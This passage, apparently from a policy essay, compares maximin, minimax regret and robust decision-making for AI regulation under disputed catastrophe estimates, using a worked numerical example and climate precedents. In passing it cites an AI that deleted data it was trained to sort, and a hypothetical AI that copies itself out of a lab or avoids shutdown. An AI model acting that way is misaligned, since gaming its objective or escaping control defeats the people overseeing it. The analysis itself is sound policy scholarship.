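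The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities would be foolish to take the first option for an extra $50. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, since otherwise any imaginable disaster would justify precautions.

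AI meets Rawls's conditions only in part. The probabilities are in dispute and extinction is as unacceptable as almost any outcome could be, but most people care about the gains AI might bring. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In the worked example, the pause gives up 90 of the 100 units that AI is worth. Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when the options' worst cases differ greatly, their gains are similar and following the rule requires giving up little. Even so, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He accepts that society might end up taking too many precautions.

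In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argues less hesitantly for maximin, calling AI a prime example of a technology that warrants it. He answers Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to justify restrictions by pointing out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He also cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. That is well above the 3% median for extinction among AI experts in the 2022 tournament, but one credible high estimate is enough for maximin to apply.

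Tokson also disputes the claim that forecasters have no basis for an estimate. He would break the extinction scenario into parts and multiply their probabilities. Forecasters can judge whether AI could surpass humans by looking at chess and Go, where it already has. They can judge whether it might pursue the wrong goal by looking at a system that was trained to sort data quickly and deleted the data instead. They can judge what happens to a less capable species by looking at the extinction rate since humans came to dominate the planet, which is 100 to 1,000 times its historical level.

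This argument is in tension with Tokson's case for maximin. If multiplying the parts gives a usable probability, the government can go back to expected value, and if it doesn't, Narayanan and Kapoor have a point. Tokson could answer that the estimates are good enough to show that the threat is realistic, which is all Gardiner asks for, but not good enough to calculate with. That seems defensible, but it depends heavily on what counts as "realistic".

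His policy conclusions are also milder than the rule he appeals to. He supports laws like California's proposed SB 1047, which would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models, and calls it a small step. Under maximin, such a law is better than no law, but a stricter policy is better still whenever it improves the worst case. In the worked example, maximin would choose the pause even if having no new rules were worth a million units in the low case. Despite its title, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) doesn't argue for choosing policies by their worst outcomes. It argues that national security leaders should have plans ready for a crisis.

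### When caution has a worst case of its own

Economists have long objected that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Suppose one option brings great wealth with a probability of 99.9999% and a terrible outcome otherwise, while the other brings a very bad outcome with a probability of 60% and a nearly terrible one otherwise. Maximin picks the second, which looks absurd. Sunstein replies that the example supplies probabilities, while the rule is meant for people who have none. Milton Friedman argued that people's choices reveal probabilities. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, which doesn't show that they know the risks.

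But he concedes that a version of the complaint holds when the probability lies within a known range, as it does in the worked example. Expected value favours the pause there only if the high estimate gets more than 77% of the weight, so a government that follows maximin and pauses is acting as if the high estimate were very probably correct.

He also objects that maximin could exhaust a society's budget. A society might face 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 other dangers that are merely very bad, some of them 90% likely. Under maximin, it would spend heavily on the catastrophes. It might have nothing left after addressing the first one, and the very bad things would then happen anyway.

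The most damaging objection to maximin is that restrictions can fail. *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty* (Clarke, 2015) shows that maximin then rejects emissions cuts, however unlikely they are to fail. Suppose that the cuts cost *C* and severe climate change costs *L*. If the cuts might fail, the worst outcome with them is *C* + *L*, while the worst outcome without them is only *L*.

The same thing happens in the worked example. Suppose a rival country might ignore the restrictions and build the dangerous system anyway, so that the high-case risk stays at 30% whatever the government does. The pause would then score −290, licensing −220, light measures −201 and no new rules −200. The best choice under maximin would now be no new rules. Maximin therefore leads to either the strictest policy or none at all, depending on whether the analysis includes the possibility that restrictions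 won't work. If the rival were also less careful, restrictions would look even worse. Clarke models climate policy as a game between "China" and "the US", in which each country's efforts can be wasted because the other does too little or does enough for both.

Restrictions can also do harm by delaying benefits. Under maximin, a missed benefit, such as a cure that is never developed, counts only if it makes the worst outcome worse. It could do so if AI would have stopped a deadly pandemic. If that possibility added an expected loss of more than 20 units to the pause, the pause's worst score would fall below licensing's −40 and licensing would become the maximin choice. Sunstein warns that eliminating one worst case can create other uncertain risks, and he urges regulators to consider best cases too, since some technologies promise "miracles". A list of worst cases that includes the dangers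 of AI but omits the dangers of restricting it will nearly always favour restriction.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, draws almost the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. She argues that preventive rules can't stop harms that nobody can foresee, and that society will inevitably suffer some harm as it learns about new AI systems. She would rely on rules for particular uses, redress for people who are harmed, and insurance. This approach makes sense for harms that leave a victim to compensate and an insurer able to pay, but it offers little protection against human extinction.

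Maximin can also make evidence irrelevant. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, a 2023 paper on choosing treatments when data only partly answer the question, proves that maximin keeps the status quo regardless of the data. In the AI example, new evidence can change the choice only by discrediting the 30% estimate or by changing what the policies are expected to achieve if that estimate is right, so evidence about the low or middle case has no effect.

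### Comparing each policy with the best alternative

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book. Dominitz and Manski trace the alternative, minimax regret, to L. J. Savage's 1951 review of that book. Savage objected to the pessimism of considering only the worst case and proposed minimax regret instead.

In the worked example, the best payoffs are 99 in the low case (from no new rules), 75 in the middle case (from light measures) and −20 in the high case (from the pause). A policy's regret in each case is the best payoff minus the policy's own payoff.

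| Policy | Regret, low (0.1%) | Regret, middle (3%) | Regret, high (30%) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 5 | 180 | 180 |
| Light measures | 0.8 | 0 | 121 | 121 |
| Strict licensing | 19.4 | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| Long pause | 89.1 | 68 | 0 | 89.1 |

Licensing has the smallest number in the last column, so it is the minimax regret choice. It is never more than 20 units behind the best policy, though it isn't the best in any of the three cases.

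Light measures do badly here, even though they are the obvious low-regret option. If the high estimate is right, a government that adopted only these would be 121 units worse off than with a pause. Compared with no new rules, licensing loses 19.4 units in the low case and 2 in the middle case. Those are large losses for a low-regret measure, but licensing is still the minimax-regret policy. Showing that a measure has small downsides and is worth adding to the status quo doesn't show that it is enough.

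Minimax regret handles policies that might fail better than maximin does. In Clarke's climate example, a government that cuts emissions needlessly or without success regrets only the cost, *C*. A government that doesn't cut them, when cuts would have prevented a loss *L*, regrets *L* − *C*. Cutting emissions therefore has the smaller maximum regret whenever the potential benefit, *L*, is more than double the cost. Clarke thinks this is a plausible rule of thumb, and says that the Stern review's 2006 estimates of climate costs and benefits pass the test, while the results of later surveys are more mixed.

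In the AI example, licensing is still the minimax-regret choice if we add the possibility that restrictions achieve nothing. Its largest regret stays at 20, because the most it can waste is its cost. The result could change if restrictions backfired. If they let a less careful rival go first, and this raised the risk in the high case from 30% to more than about 40%, licensing would have a larger maximum regret than light measures.

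### How fragile is the answer?

Minimax regret does not require weights on the estimates, but someone still has to decide which estimates to include. If the government dismissed the 30% figure and set the top of its range at a lower value, *p*, licensing's largest regret would be 19.4, from the low case. The regret of light measures at the top of the range would be 400*p* − 19, which is smaller than 19.4 when *p* is below about 9.6%, so light measures would then be the minimax-regret choice. The pause would be the choice if the government included an estimate above about 53%.

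Estimates between the lowest and the highest have no effect. Each policy's payoff falls in a straight line as the risk rises, so regret is always largest at one end of the range. The lowest estimate also has little influence, since reducing it from 0.1% to zero only raises licensing's regret in that case from 19.4 to 20. Whoever supplies the highest estimate that the government takes seriously has most of the influence. This could reward exaggeration, because a campaigner for a pause would only need to get one estimate of 55% onto the list.

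Actual estimates fall on both sides of the 9.6% threshold. A range that stopped at the tournament experts' 3% median for extinction would lead to light measures, and one that reached the 20% at which the concerned group finished the 2023 collaboration would lead to licensing. The government has to say whether the concerned group's estimate is credible enough to count, but not how likely the group is to be right. Dominitz and Manski want decision makers to avoid both unfounded certainty and what they call nihilism, which means ignoring credible information and treating almost anything as possible. They admit that this advice is still vague because it depends on words like "credible" and "realistic". Clarke acknowledges that choosing which states to consider implies a probability threshold. A Bayesian would say that the method therefore uses probabilities without stating them, and this seems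 right, although "is 10% credible?" is an easier question to answer than "what is the probability?"

The choice also depends on the size of the loss. Minimax regret selects licensing if a catastrophe would cause a loss of between about 320 and 1,760 units, light measures if the loss would be smaller, and the pause if it would be larger. AI without a catastrophe is worth 100 units in the example, so minimax regret selects the pause for anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 18 times as bad as losing the benefits of AI, as many people believe of extinction.

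The answer also depends on what counts as a state of the world. If a government refuses to use any probabilities, even within a risk case, it has to compare final outcomes, and both rules change their recommendations although the facts are the same. None of the four policies rules out a catastrophe, so the worst outcome under each is a catastrophe plus the policy's cost. That comes to −900 with no new rules and −990 with the pause, so maximin picks no new rules. Minimax regret picks the pause, because the pause can waste at most 90 units, while each of the other policies might fail to prevent a catastrophe that the pause would have prevented, a regret of more than 900.

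Regret also depends on which options are considered. Suppose there is a fifth policy, "accelerate", under which the government subsidises AI development and removes existing rules. Its payoff is 210 in the low case, 0 in the middle case and −500 in the high case.

| Policy | Largest regret, original four options | Largest regret with "accelerate" added |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 180 | 180 |
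| Light measures | 121 | 121 |
| Strict licensing | 20 | 130.4 |
| Long pause | 89.1 | 200.1 |
| Accelerate | not on the list | 480 |

Adding acceleration to the options changes the choice under minimax regret, even though acceleration has by far the largest regret and so isn't chosen itself. It raises the best payoff in the low case from 99 to 210, which raises licensing's regret there from 19.4 to 130.4. Light measures now have the smallest maximum regret.

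Decision theorists call this *menu dependence*. It counts against minimax regret because most people would say that a rejected option shouldn't change the ranking of the others. In 1954, the mathematician John Milnor included a version of this requirement among the axioms he used to compare decision rules. Minimax regret violates it, while maximin satisfies it because each policy's score depends only on its own payoffs.

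How much this matters depends on what role axioms should play in choosing a rule. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the econometrician Manski (2026) explains that the theorems in this field show which patterns of choice correspond to which rules, and he prefers to judge a rule by its consequences. Sunstein finds the formal work on maximin inconclusive. One can also defend menu dependence directly. If acceleration is available and the risk is low, a government that chooses licensing gives up 130 units, and that loss seems relevant to its choice.

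In practice, a lobbyist could weaken the recommended policy by getting officials to list an extravagant option that nobody intends to choose. In this example, acceleration would have to yield more than about 200 in the low case, twice as much as having no new rules, before the rule stopped recommending licensing. A yield of 150 would not change the choice. Officials who use the rule should therefore be as strict about which options they list as about which estimates they admit.

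Removing options can also change which policy has the smallest maximum regret. If the only choices are no new rules and the pause, their largest regrets are 180 and 89.1, so minimax regret favors the pause. A debate limited to those two choices makes the pause look like the prudent compromise because it leaves out the actual compromise policies.

### What happened when economists tried it on climate change

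In climate policy, as in AI policy, experts disagree about both facts and values. Climate scientists have several credible models that give different forecasts. They usually average the forecasts, although nobody has found a reliable way to choose the weights. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio proposed using minimax regret instead. They compared six policies, each the best choice under a different one of six climate models, and calculated how costly each policy would be if another model were correct.

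A follow-up study by the same economists, *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022), also varied the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists shrink future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. Part of this rate reflects a disputed value judgement about how much people owe to future generations. Nicholas Stern put that part at 0.1% a year and called for rapid cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus put it at 3% and favoured slower ones.

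The study combined seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, with six climate models to get 42 possible states of the world. The economists compared 43 policies, one designed for each state and one that did nothing, and repeated the comparison for nine combinations of abatement costs and climate damages.

In all nine cases, the minimax-regret choice was a policy designed for a 2% discount rate, close to the bottom of the range. In seven of the nine, peak warming stayed below 2°C even if the most sensitive of the six models was right. In the other two, which combined the highest abatement costs with low or medium damages, warming peaked at 2.7°C and 2.2°C.

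This is probably because mistakes in one direction are much larger. In the study's main illustration, which uses a 5% discount rate, doing nothing costs 0.79% of the present value of future world output, compared with 0.51% under the best policy. At a 1% rate, doing nothing costs 42% and the best policy 3.5%. A government that does nothing because it trusts the high rate could therefore be making a very large mistake. The rule still leads to a less cautious policy than the most cautious ones, which are designed for a 1% rate, much as it leads to something less cautious than the pause in the AI example.

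DeCanio and colleagues suggest that minimax regret could help people with incompatible views agree, because it limits how far the policy falls short of what any of them thinks best. This may be the strongest argument for using it on AI. Someone who trusts the low estimate would think that licensing falls 19.4 units short of the best policy, and someone who trusts the high estimate would think that it falls 20 units short, so they would be about equally dissatisfied. The first person would think that the pause falls 89.1 units short, and the second would think that having no new rules falls 180 short. The argument assumes that both sides measure losses on the same scale, and a person who values future generations highly won't accept that a catastrophe is a loss of only 1,000 units.

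The climate results are illustrations more than recommendations. In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), Manski acknowledges that the model is relatively simple. It leaves out uncertainty about future emissions without new policy and about the shape of the cost and damage functions, and it measures welfare by world output, regardless of how that output is distributed. It also fixes the whole path of emissions cuts at the start and doesn't revise it as evidence comes in.

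A similar study of AI policy would have weaker foundations. The six climate models share the same basic physics, and scientists can check them against past temperatures. Estimates of AI catastrophe aren't based on comparable models, so the states would have to come from the forecasters' own judgement. Dominitz and Manski apply this framework to AI, but they ask whether AI systems will become better than people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data, not how to regulate them.

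### Can a government split the difference?

The discussion so far has assumed that the government must choose one policy for everyone. When it can give different people different treatments, the minimax-regret choice is often to do so. Suppose an established treatment, A, saves 50% of patients and a new one, B, saves between 30% and 90%. Giving everyone A could leave the survival rate 40 percentage points below the best possible, and giving everyone B could leave it 20 points below.

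Manski's rule says how to divide the patients. If *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest plausible success rates of each treatment, the share who should receive B is

$$\frac{U_B - L_A}{(U_B - L_A) + (U_A - L_B)}.$$

Here the share of patients given B is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds. If B turns out to save 90%, the third who received A lose 40 percentage points each, an average loss of 13.3 points across all patients. If B saves only 30%, the two-thirds who received it lose 20 points each, which also averages 13.3. Dividing the patients rules out a larger average loss but accepts the risk of a smaller one. Maximin would give everyone A, because A saves 50% and B might save only 30%.

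*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) extends the point to any choice between two options when we don't know which is better. The minimax-regret choice is always a mix of the two if mixing is possible, and the largest regret is higher if it isn't. The law sometimes prevents mixing because, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes, a government may have to treat similar people alike.

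Manski has proposed dividing places as well as patients. In the first summer of the pandemic, *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) suggested that some parts of the United States try to suppress the virus while others only slowed its spread. This would protect the country from making the same huge mistake everywhere, and it would produce evidence. As results came in, the federal government could use incentives to shift more places to the policy that was working better.

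The division rule assumes that the treatment one person receives doesn't affect what happens to anyone else. This holds only roughly for Covid policy, because infected people cross state borders, and it fails for a global AI catastrophe. If half the world's AI developers pause and the other half carry on, people in the pausing countries give up the benefits of further development, but a catastrophe that starts elsewhere kills them too. After a catastrophe, nobody could compare the two halves and adopt the better policy. The rule could still apply to AI harms that stay local, such as mistakes in hiring or medical diagnosis, where states could try different regulations and learn from each other.

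A government could also choose a policy by tossing a weighted coin. If the only options were no new rules and the pause, giving the pause a two-thirds chance would reduce the largest expected regret from 89.1 to about 60. But the whole world would live under whichever policy came up, and the regret could be as large as if the government had chosen that policy deliberately. Licensing has a largest regret of 20, without leaving the choice to chance.

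## How does robust decision-making look for policies that hold up across many futures?

Minimax regret judges a policy by the one case in which it falls furthest short of the best alternative. Robust decision-making (RDM) also considers all the other cases. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and try to redesign it to fail less often. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the method around 2000.

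In robust decision-making (RDM), analysts start with the proposed policies and look for what would make each one fail. In a conventional analysis, they first settle how likely each future is and then work out which policy is best. Officials who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and at 30% can therefore use the same RDM analysis, as long as they agree that both figures belong in the range it covers.

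RDM's developers sometimes describe it as a way to reduce a complex problem to a few trade-offs, leaving the choice to officials. But as Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?*, the developers also recommend a rule for making that choice, called *robust satisficing*. It means choosing an option that meets a set standard across a wide range of futures, instead of the option that scores highest.

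### The steps, with an example from California

The first step is to agree on the goals, the possible policies, the uncertainties and a model that connects them. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes how Groves and Lempert did this in a 2007 study of urban water supply on California's South Coast. Their goal was to keep costs down, and they compared 24 strategies that mixed new supply projects with efficiency improvements. Their model of water demand had 16 uncertain inputs, including population growth. They left out climate uncertainty to keep the problem simple.

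The second step is to run the policies through the model many times. Groves and Lempert sampled 500 combinations of values for the 16 inputs and simulated the years 2000 to 2030. This is a small sample, since even allowing only a high and a low value for each input gives 65,536 possible combinations.

The analysts then have to define failure. Groves and Lempert started with the strategy that looked best under the state water department's projections. They counted it as failing in any future where another strategy beat it by more than a chosen amount, so their test used regret.

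The third step, *scenario discovery*, is to find what the failures have in common. A data-mining algorithm searches the results for simple combinations of conditions, called boxes, that contain many failures and few successes. In the California study, it found two boxes, described by only three of the 16 inputs. The state built more supply than it needed in one, "Soft Landing", and too little in the other, "Rapid Growth".

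These boxes are only approximate. Together they contained 75% of the failures (their *coverage*). The strategy failed in 63% of the futures in the first box and 61% in the second (their *density*), so it did acceptably well in nearly four in ten of the futures in the boxes. Groves and Lempert could have used the algorithm to find tighter boxes, but officials can discuss two scenarios with three conditions much more easily than a long list of sixteen.

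The fourth step is to improve the strategy based on where it fails. The analysts then run the new version through the same futures. If the test depends on regret, they may also have to reassess the old strategies, because adding a better one can turn an earlier success into a failure.

Helgeson notes a possible bias in this procedure. The boxes show what most affects the strategy the analysts started with, and they may be a poor guide to the alternatives. A ministry that always started with its own plan would learn more about that plan than about any other. Repeating the exercise from other starting strategies reduces the problem but leaves officials with several different analyses of the same decision.

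The last step is to compare the trade-offs between the remaining policies, and analysts can use probabilities again at this stage. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of a climate policy study from 2000, in which Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 simulated futures to compare a carbon tax with a combination of a tax and subsidies for clean technology. They mapped which policy was better given the probability that climate damage would be high and the probability that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale. The combination was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. Officials who used the map didn't need exact probabilities, only a view about which side of the boundary between the two policies the probabilities fell on. Because the map used only a few of the uncertainties, the method also includes a final search through the others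 to find futures that would overturn the conclusion.

### Applying it to the AI example

The worked example is much simpler than these studies. Its model has four payoff formulas, and its only uncertain input is *p*, the probability of catastrophe without new rules. Suppose *p* could be anywhere from 0 to 30% and a policy fails when its regret is above 20 units. Having no new rules then fails when *p* is above about 6.7%, light measures fail above 9.75%, and the long pause fails below about 16.7%. Strict licensing doesn't fail at any *p* in this range.

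Licensing barely passes, because its regret equals the threshold of 20 at both ends of the range. That threshold, a fifth of AI's value without a catastrophe, is also arbitrary, and a stricter or more lenient one gives different results.

| Policy | Fails if regret above 10 is failure | Above 20 | Above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | *p* above 5% | *p* above 6.7% | *p* above 11.7% |
| Light measures | *p* above 7.25% | *p* above 9.75% | *p* above 17.25% |
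| Strict licensing | *p* below 2.25% or above 26.7% | nowhere | nowhere |
| Long pause | *p* below 20% | *p* below 16.7% | *p* below 6.7% |

With a threshold of 10, no policy passes everywhere. Licensing passes over most of the range but fails in the low and high cases, which are the ones the two camps believe in. With a threshold of 90, both licensing and the pause pass everywhere, and the test can't distinguish between them. A government could adjust the threshold until its favourite policy passed, so it should set the threshold before seeing the results.

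The range of *p* also matters. If *p* could be as high as 50%, licensing would fail the original test at every value above 30%, because the pause would be more than 20 units better.

The example is more realistic if the loss from a catastrophe is also uncertain, say anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000 units. Licensing then fails whenever *p* multiplied by the loss is more than 300, which is true in about 45% of futures if we spread them evenly over both ranges. A scenario-discovery algorithm might return the box "*p* above 15% and loss above 2,000". Licensing fails everywhere in that box, but the box contains only 55% of the failures. Widening it to "*p* above 10% and loss above 1,500" raises the coverage to about 90% but lowers the density from 100% to about 81%.

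Either box shows the government when licensing fails, which the overall figure of 45% does not. Licensing fails when a catastrophe is both fairly likely and much worse than the example first assumed, and a pause would have been better in those futures. The government could revise the policy by starting with licensing and preparing to pause if the danger turns out to be that large.

### Policies with triggers

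Such a policy is called *adaptive*. It states in advance what the government will monitor (the *signposts*), what level of a signpost will prompt a change (the *trigger*), and what the government will then do. Planners can connect several adaptive policies into *adaptive pathways*, which show what to switch to when the current policy stops meeting its goals and which later options each choice leaves open.

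Helgeson's example is a plan for Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport, which wanted to keep its share of European air traffic without making life much worse for its neighbours. The basic plan was to use the existing runways more efficiently and start work on a new runway and terminal. More noise was certain, so the plan would include insulation or compensation from the start. The airline KLM might move its hub to Paris, so the airport would hedge by attracting other airlines. If emissions from planes using the airport rose by more than 10%, landing fees would go up for the dirtier planes.

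AI companies already have triggers of their own. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes safety policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability. The companies commit to halting or withholding a model if the safeguards aren't ready. But each policy mainly covers what one company will do about its own models, and it treats dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons separately. Triggers can also loosen a policy. Mengesha notes that Anthropic lets itself lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them.

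Governments have been vaguer about what would make them change course. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All of them can change, but none specifies what information would prompt a change. For instance, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its list of high-risk systems. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency have limits too. Still, a pathway needs specified triggers to be more than a promise to reconsider, and these frameworks lack them.

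Triggers could help with the disagreement over AI because people with very different risk estimates can accept the same trigger. A sceptic who is sure that no AI system will ever copy itself and avoid shutdown expects to give up very little by agreeing to a pause if one does. Mengesha makes a similar point about companies and governments, which can tell each other how they would respond to signs of danger even if they disagree about how likely the danger is.

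This approach fails if the trigger comes too late. Aircraft emissions rise over years and anyone can measure them, while a dangerous AI system might be secret or cause a catastrophe before anyone sees a warning. Someone who gives a high estimate of the risk because she expects little warning has no reason to accept a pause that begins only after a warning. Monitoring also costs money. If it added one unit to the cost of licensing in the worked example, licensing's regret at *p* = 0 would rise from 20 to 21, and licensing would no longer pass everywhere.

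### What people have done for AI

An online series for AI governance researchers, *Decision-making Under Deep Uncertainty* (unrelated to the climate chapter with the same title), proposes building a full simulation in which developers, regulators, AI systems and the public each follow their own rules of behaviour and react to one another. The uncertainties would include the speed of AI progress, the number of secret laboratories and the public's willingness to push back. Analysts would use the model to search for good combinations of policies, such as audits, licences and chip controls, and then test them in tens of thousands of futures. When a reader asked what such a model would conclude, the author replied that it was hard to say before building one, and that nobody had yet used these methods for AI governance.

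That still seems to be the case. Several more recent papers recommend methods of this kind without carrying them out. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and suggests testing regulations in models first to reveal side effects and how people might adapt. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM as one way for governments to choose which emergency capabilities to pay for. Governments would prioritize capabilities that are valuable in many futures and cheap protection against the worst futures, and would revisit the list at agreed signposts.

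Jones's 10 million runs on safety spending are probably the closest thing to a large simulation, but he found the best amount to spend under each set of assumptions and then averaged the results. An RDM study would have taken a fixed budget, say 5% of GDP, and looked for the conditions under which it would be a serious mistake.

Mengesha also uses RDM as a way of thinking about the problem, without running a simulation. He argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what everyone would do if prevention failed. He proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", for which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as an AI model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to make itself smarter. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans listing their triggers for acting,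 the actions they would take and the resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

This would be a kind of stress test run by people instead of a computer. It could show that two companies were each relying on the other to act first, but not whether their plans would work. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out.

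#### Eight worlds and four fires

Other work on AI uses tables of scenarios that the authors fill in by judgement. The best-known recent example is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), by Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and they describe a suitable American strategy for each.

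In the first world, superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. The United States might need a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project and the tightest export controls it can enforce. In the eighth world, superintelligence is not possible, copying is easy and China is not racing, so the main contest is over whose AI systems other countries adopt.

The table is most useful for showing which policies depend on a hidden assumption. Export controls on chips are valuable in the worlds where copying is hard, but nearly useless where copying is easy because China has developed good chips. In the seventh world, the controls might even hold back American exports. Someone who favours strict controls is therefore probably assuming that copying is hard, and people can then debate whether it is.

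Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely as a base case, hedge against the worst of the others, and identify which policies work in several worlds, which are reversible and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of movement along the three axes and update the odds. This has a lot in common with RDM, including the signposts, but an important difference is how policies are evaluated. In the California study, a model worked out how each strategy performed, so the results could surprise its designers. Sullivan and Feldman judge for themselves how each policy would perform in the eight worlds, so their table can help them organise their beliefs but is unlikely to reveal that those beliefs are wrong.

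The probability of catastrophe isn't one of the three axes either. Sullivan and Feldman discuss loss of control over AI in several of the worlds and suggest that a later version could distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. In the current version, two people who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 30% could agree that they were in the first world and still want opposite policies.

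RAND has published scenarios for AI, though not an RDM study. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries compete in five related races over AI, including developing it, adopting it and managing its risks. He expects accidents to become a normal part of life with AI and compares them to fires. His four futures range from one where they are small and rare to one where a "firestorm" does far more damage than AI does good.

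Jackson's main claim is that a country that loses the race to develop advanced AI could still come out ahead by handling accidents better. He illustrates this with a chart of the two middle futures, where the runner-up gets the technology later but has costs 5% lower than the winner's. In both, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner.

The chart is an illustration with invented quantities, and its result depends heavily on them. Suppose AI brings benefits of 100 a year and accidents cause the winner losses of 90. The winner gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5, so a runner-up that starts five years late catches up about 16 years after the winner began. If accidents cause the winner losses of only 50, the annual gains are 50 and 52.5, and catching up takes 105 years. A small advantage in safety can decide the race only when accidents cancel nearly all of the benefits. An RDM study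 would look for this kind of condition.

Jackson also deliberately leaves out human extinction and other global catastrophes because he thinks futures between the extremes have had too little attention. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means his scenarios can't help a government decide how to respond to the disputed catastrophe estimates.

### What could a simulation of AI catastrophe be based on?

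Real simulations are scarce partly because of neglect and partly because nobody has a validated model of AI catastrophe to run. Robalino and Lempert required each of their 1,611 futures to reproduce the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years, which ruled out many combinations of assumptions. There is no record of AI catastrophes to test assumptions against.

The people who developed RDM were used to this complaint. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the combat modellers there to predict the war while the British fleet was still at sea. The modellers refused, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. RDM grew out of the argument over what such insight is worth. In RDM, a model can be useful without being accurate if analysts use it to trace what follows from many different assumptions. This can show officials which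 assumptions a policy depends on, and therefore which ones to debate.

This answer has limits. Running the worked example's four formulas with 10,000 values of *p* would locate the break-even points precisely, but it wouldn't help us estimate *p* or test the example's assumption that licensing removes 60% of the risk. A more elaborate simulation would contain more such assumptions, and its builders' shared beliefs would be harder to spot. If it were built so that companies obey the rules in all 10,000 futures, licensing's success in every one wouldn't be 10,000 independent pieces of evidence that licensing works.

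Modelling part of the problem is more promising. Analysts have data on how fast companies increase their computing power, what it costs to comply with regulations and how quickly people have contained past cyberattacks. A simulation could test, across many rates of AI progress, whether a reporting rule would give regulators enough time to act. This would reveal some bad rules without requiring an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

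*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends using forecasts to set up scenarios, not as single figures to optimise around. It also says that planning for the harder scenarios often produces tools that are useful in the easier ones. This is plausible for emergency communications or staff who can evaluate AI systems, but it isn't true of the long pause, which gives up a great deal if the risk is low.

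There is also little evidence that RDM leads to better decisions about the distant future. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that the method is too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results of policies chosen with it. Existing evaluations mostly cover how people use the tools and what they think of them. The case for robust satisficing must therefore rest largely on whether it makes sense as a principle, and Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to it.

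### Does counting futures bring probabilities back in?

Robust decision-making (RDM) is meant for people who have no agreed probabilities. But to say that a policy succeeds in most futures, someone has to measure the share of futures in which it succeeds, and that measure can function just like a probability.

The worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose again that regret above 10 counts as failure. One analyst spaces the values of *p* evenly between 0 and 30%. Another thinks the difference between 0.1% and 1% is as important as that between 1% and 10%, so gives each doubling of *p* between 0.1% and 30% the same weight.

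| Policy | Share of futures passed, even spacing | Share passed, equal weight per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 17% | 69% |
| Light measures | 24% | 75% |
| Strict licensing | 81% | 43% |
| Long pause | 33% | 7% |

The first analyst would recommend licensing and the second would recommend light measures, though they agree on every payoff and on the threshold. Neither way of spacing the values is obviously neutral. Robust decision-making was supposed to avoid the disagreement between the arithmetic and the geometric mean, but much the same disagreement arises here.

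Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to the method's origins. RDM's developers took inspiration from Martin Starr, who in the 1960s proposed considering every possible assignment of probabilities and choosing the option that is best under the largest number of them. He openly gave each assignment the same probability. The statistician L. J. Savage's objection to probabilities of probabilities was that anybody who has them also has an ordinary probability, which is their average. An analyst who treats every value of *p* from 0 to 30% as equally likely to be right is committed to a probability of 15%, and might as well use it to calculate expected values.

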